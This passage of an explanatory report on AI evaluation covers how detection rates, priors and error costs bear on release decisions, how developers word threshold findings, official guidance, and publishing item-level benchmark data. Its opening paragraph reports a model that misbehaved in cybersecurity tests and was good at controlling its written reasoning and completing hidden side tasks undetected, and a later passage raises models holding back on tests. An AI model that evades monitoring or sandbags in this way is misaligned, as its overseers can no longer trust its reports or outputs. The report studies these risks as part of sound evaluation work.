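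A developer can become more concerned about its models' safety even when monitoring detects few problems. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reported detected problems in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and no sign of sandbagging. Yet Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1 was also unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which would make the low rate of detected problems less reassuring.

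## Using results in decisions

A developer that has estimated how likely a model is to be dangerous still has to decide whether to release it. This decision is the last of Kane's four steps. Better testing alone can't settle it, because people who agree about the evidence may disagree about how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

### Choosing a cutoff

Suppose a regulator wants to hold back any model that exceeds a danger threshold, such as being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Before testing, the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model exceeds it. The test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model exceeds the threshold. For 1,000 such models, the expected results are

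| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the threshold | 90 | 10 |
| Doesn't exceed it | 90 | 810 |

Only half of the 180 flagged models exceed the threshold, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. Of the 820 unflagged models, ten (1.2%) exceed it.

Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the costs. Say that holding back a harmless model costs 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one costs C. If a model has a probability p of being dangerous, releasing it costs pC on average and holding it back costs 1 − p. Releasing it is therefore better only if

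p < 1 / (1 + C)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 0.99%, and the regulator should hold back even an unflagged model. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the limit is 2.0%, and the regulator can release the unflagged model.

At C = 100 the regulator would hold back every model whatever the result, so the test is useless for this decision. But most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff for flagging a model. Suppose a lower cutoff would catch 98% of dangerous models but flag 30% of harmless ones. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 models.

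| Policy | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back | Cost if C = 100 | Cost if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Hold back everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Original cutoff | 10 | 90 | 1,090 | 140 |
| Lower cutoff | 2 | 270 | 470 | 280 |

For the same models and test, the lower cutoff is best when C is 100 and the original one is best when C is 5. Any cutoff therefore implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if someone picked it because it was a round number. The developer loses sales by holding back a harmless model, while strangers may suffer most of the harm if it releases a dangerous one. This is a good reason not to let the developer choose the cutoff alone.

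The calculation also depends on the test's error rates. If weak elicitation cuts detection from 90% to 60%, the test at the original cutoff misses 40 of the 100 dangerous models, and an unflagged model has a 40/850 = 4.7% chance of exceeding the threshold. At C = 50, a regulator who still believed the 90% figure would release the model, although the real risk is more than twice the limit. The regulator couldn't detect the mistake from the test result, which shows only that the model wasn't flagged.

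The 10% prior is the hardest number to defend. With the original test, a prior of 1% would give an unflagged model a risk of 0.1%, and a prior of 30% would give it 4.5%. Nobody has 1,000 comparable models whose dangers are already known, so the prior has to come from experience with earlier models and from expert judgment. It should usually rise as models improve, so a clean result that was reassuring for last year's model may not be enough for this year's.

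The regulator may also have a third option, which is to allow release with safeguards. Suppose these prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model, and cost a fifth as much as holding back a harmless one. At a risk of 4.7% and C = 100, the average costs are

- release: 0.047 × 100 = 4.7
- hold back: 0.953 × 1 = 0.95
- release with safeguards: 0.047 × 10 + 0.953 × 0.2 = 0.66

Safeguards are the best choice here, but only if they really prevent 90% of the harm, and that claim needs its own test.

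### How developers word their findings

Developers seldom publish the probability that a model has reached a threshold. If a developer's tests leave a 5% chance that it has, the developer could truthfully write either "we cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" or "our tests did not show that the model has reached the threshold". The first wording suggests treating the model as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't, and the second suggests treating it as safe until someone shows otherwise.

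OpenAI used the first kind of wording in August 2026, when it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, a level on its scale of cybersecurity capabilities. A developer can say this without having seen the model carry out a Critical-level attack, if the model did well on the available tests and none was hard enough to show the limits of its ability. Anyone who wants to treat the model as less than Critical then has to prove that it is.

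OpenAI later designated Astra as Critical. Readers need to know whether this is a claim that Astra has the capability or only a decision to apply the safeguards for that level. A claim about capability should rest on demonstrated successes, such as attacks on well-defended systems, while the August finding could have been enough to justify applying the safeguards.

In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of its chemical and biological thresholds but not the next. Successes on relevant tasks can support a finding that a model reached a threshold, but a finding that it did not depends on what the model failed to do, or on experts' judgment that its help fell short. A reader therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, and whether the model might have been holding back. A finding of "not reached" leaves the burden of proof with whoever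 thinks the model is more dangerous. That may be reasonable after strong elicitation, but in the regulator's example, the same result carried four times the risk when elicitation was weak.

No finite test can reduce the chance of a rare capability to zero, so a developer could say "cannot rule out" about nearly any model. This cautious wording is much more informative if the developer also gives a rough probability and says what result would have ruled the capability out.

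### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on evaluation deals more with testing and reporting than with the decision that follows. In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, with voluntary practices for setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST wants evaluators to state the intended use and the construct, quantify uncertainty and avoid overgeneralizing. Following the practice called "Report Qualified Claims", the coding firm might report that A passed 80% of 200 short tasks in a particular harness, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85% for similar tasks, rather than that A is a good programmer.

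*Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known organization called The Box Commons, complains that the draft overlooks people without technical training who rely on evaluation results. It notes that these results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, though it also asked business decision-makers and procurement specialists for comments. The complaint seems fair, since an insurer can't set a premium from a pass rate without knowing how often failures lead to claims and how much those claims cost. The Princeton team's comment on the draft asks NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because the draft concentrates on capabilities. NAAIMES's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results.

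The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary too, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, developers who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations with three qualities:

- Internal validity: the results are sound within the test itself. This covers much of Kane's scoring and generalization steps, and is broader than the question in a randomized trial of whether AI caused the difference.
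- External validity: the results are a reasonable guide to behavior outside the test, which is Kane's extrapolation step.
- Reproducibility: others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Reproducibility is no substitute for validity, since a faulty test can give every laboratory the same wrong score.

In NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), an organization starts with its own goals and goes through four stages to design an assessment that suits them. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The systems then go through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organization wants to measure. The coding firm, for example, might want fewer faulty releases, and could combine its 200 tasks with the month of shadow use. The framework can help it collect relevant evidence,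 but the firm still has to decide how many faulty releases it will tolerate.

In November NIST sought comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence. Uplift is the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could already do, and many danger thresholds depend on it.

### Publishing the result for every item

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns that governments may end up relying on incomplete or selectively reported results. One remedy is to publish the whole response matrix, along with the items and the models' answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*.

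One study used 66 models' results on 567 MMLU questions to calculate how strongly the models' marks on each question correlated with their scores on all the others. A good question should have a clearly positive correlation, because models that do well elsewhere should be more likely to get it right. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations that were near zero or negative, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, had far fewer questions like these, as its makers intended, but some remained after expert review.

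Jiang and colleagues' other example is a set of 1,000 simple deduction questions. A typical question is what Emily is afraid of, given that she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. They grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. If the test measured only deduction, the correct answer shouldn't have affected the grouping, but most of the questions with the answer "wolf" fell in one group and most of those with the answer "sheep" in another. The scores may therefore partly reflect which animal a model tends to name, which nobody could have discovered from the average scores.

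Item-level results also let a buyer make the paired comparison of A and B, and let a regulator see whether a model's three failures in 300 safety trials were leaked passwords or badly formatted refusals. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over eight million responses.

The main argument against publishing test data is contamination. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* gives this as the reason NIST keeps its test data secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, which Scale AI developed with a NIST center. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Publishing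 tests on subjects like this chemistry also raises the worry that a detailed correct answer might help someone do harm.

Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between those who own the data and everyone else, and that published items and results help researchers detect contamination. This only partly answers the concern, because detecting contamination doesn't make the test usable again. Their argument that secrecy limits scrutiny is stronger. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, also says that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to check, though he was writing for Hugging Face, a company whose business depends on open sharing.

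Evaluators who keep a test's text secret can still publish more than a total score. They could release each model's mark on each item under a code number, with a label for items that share a source. Scale says the roughly 30 models it tested on DualChem were generally about 50% accurate, and the best about 67%. With coded marks, outsiders could check whether the best models' lead came from a few related questions. They would need an independent auditor with access to the text to find out why a particular question gave odd results. The evaluators could publish the harmless items when they retire the test.

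### Questions for judging a published evaluation

Bean and colleagues end their review with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks, including analyzing the errors models make. Readers who have only the finished report can ask a shorter set of questions, one for each inference.

1. Scoring: did anyone check a sample of the passes as well as the failures? An audit of failures alone won't find tests that accept wrong answers.
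2. Generalization: how did the evaluators choose the tasks, and how much would the score vary with another set? A margin of error based only on reruns doesn't answer this.
3. Interpretation: what connects the score with the property in the headline, apart from the benchmark's name? If the claim is that a system can't do something, what did the testers try before they gave up?
4. Comparison: did each system get a suitable set-up and the same number of chances, including any private attempts?
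5. Extrapolation: has anyone compared the test results with what happens when the intended users do the intended work?
6. Decision: what would each kind of mistake cost, who would pay for it, and what result would have led to a different decision? If no result would have, the decision rests on something other than the evaluation.
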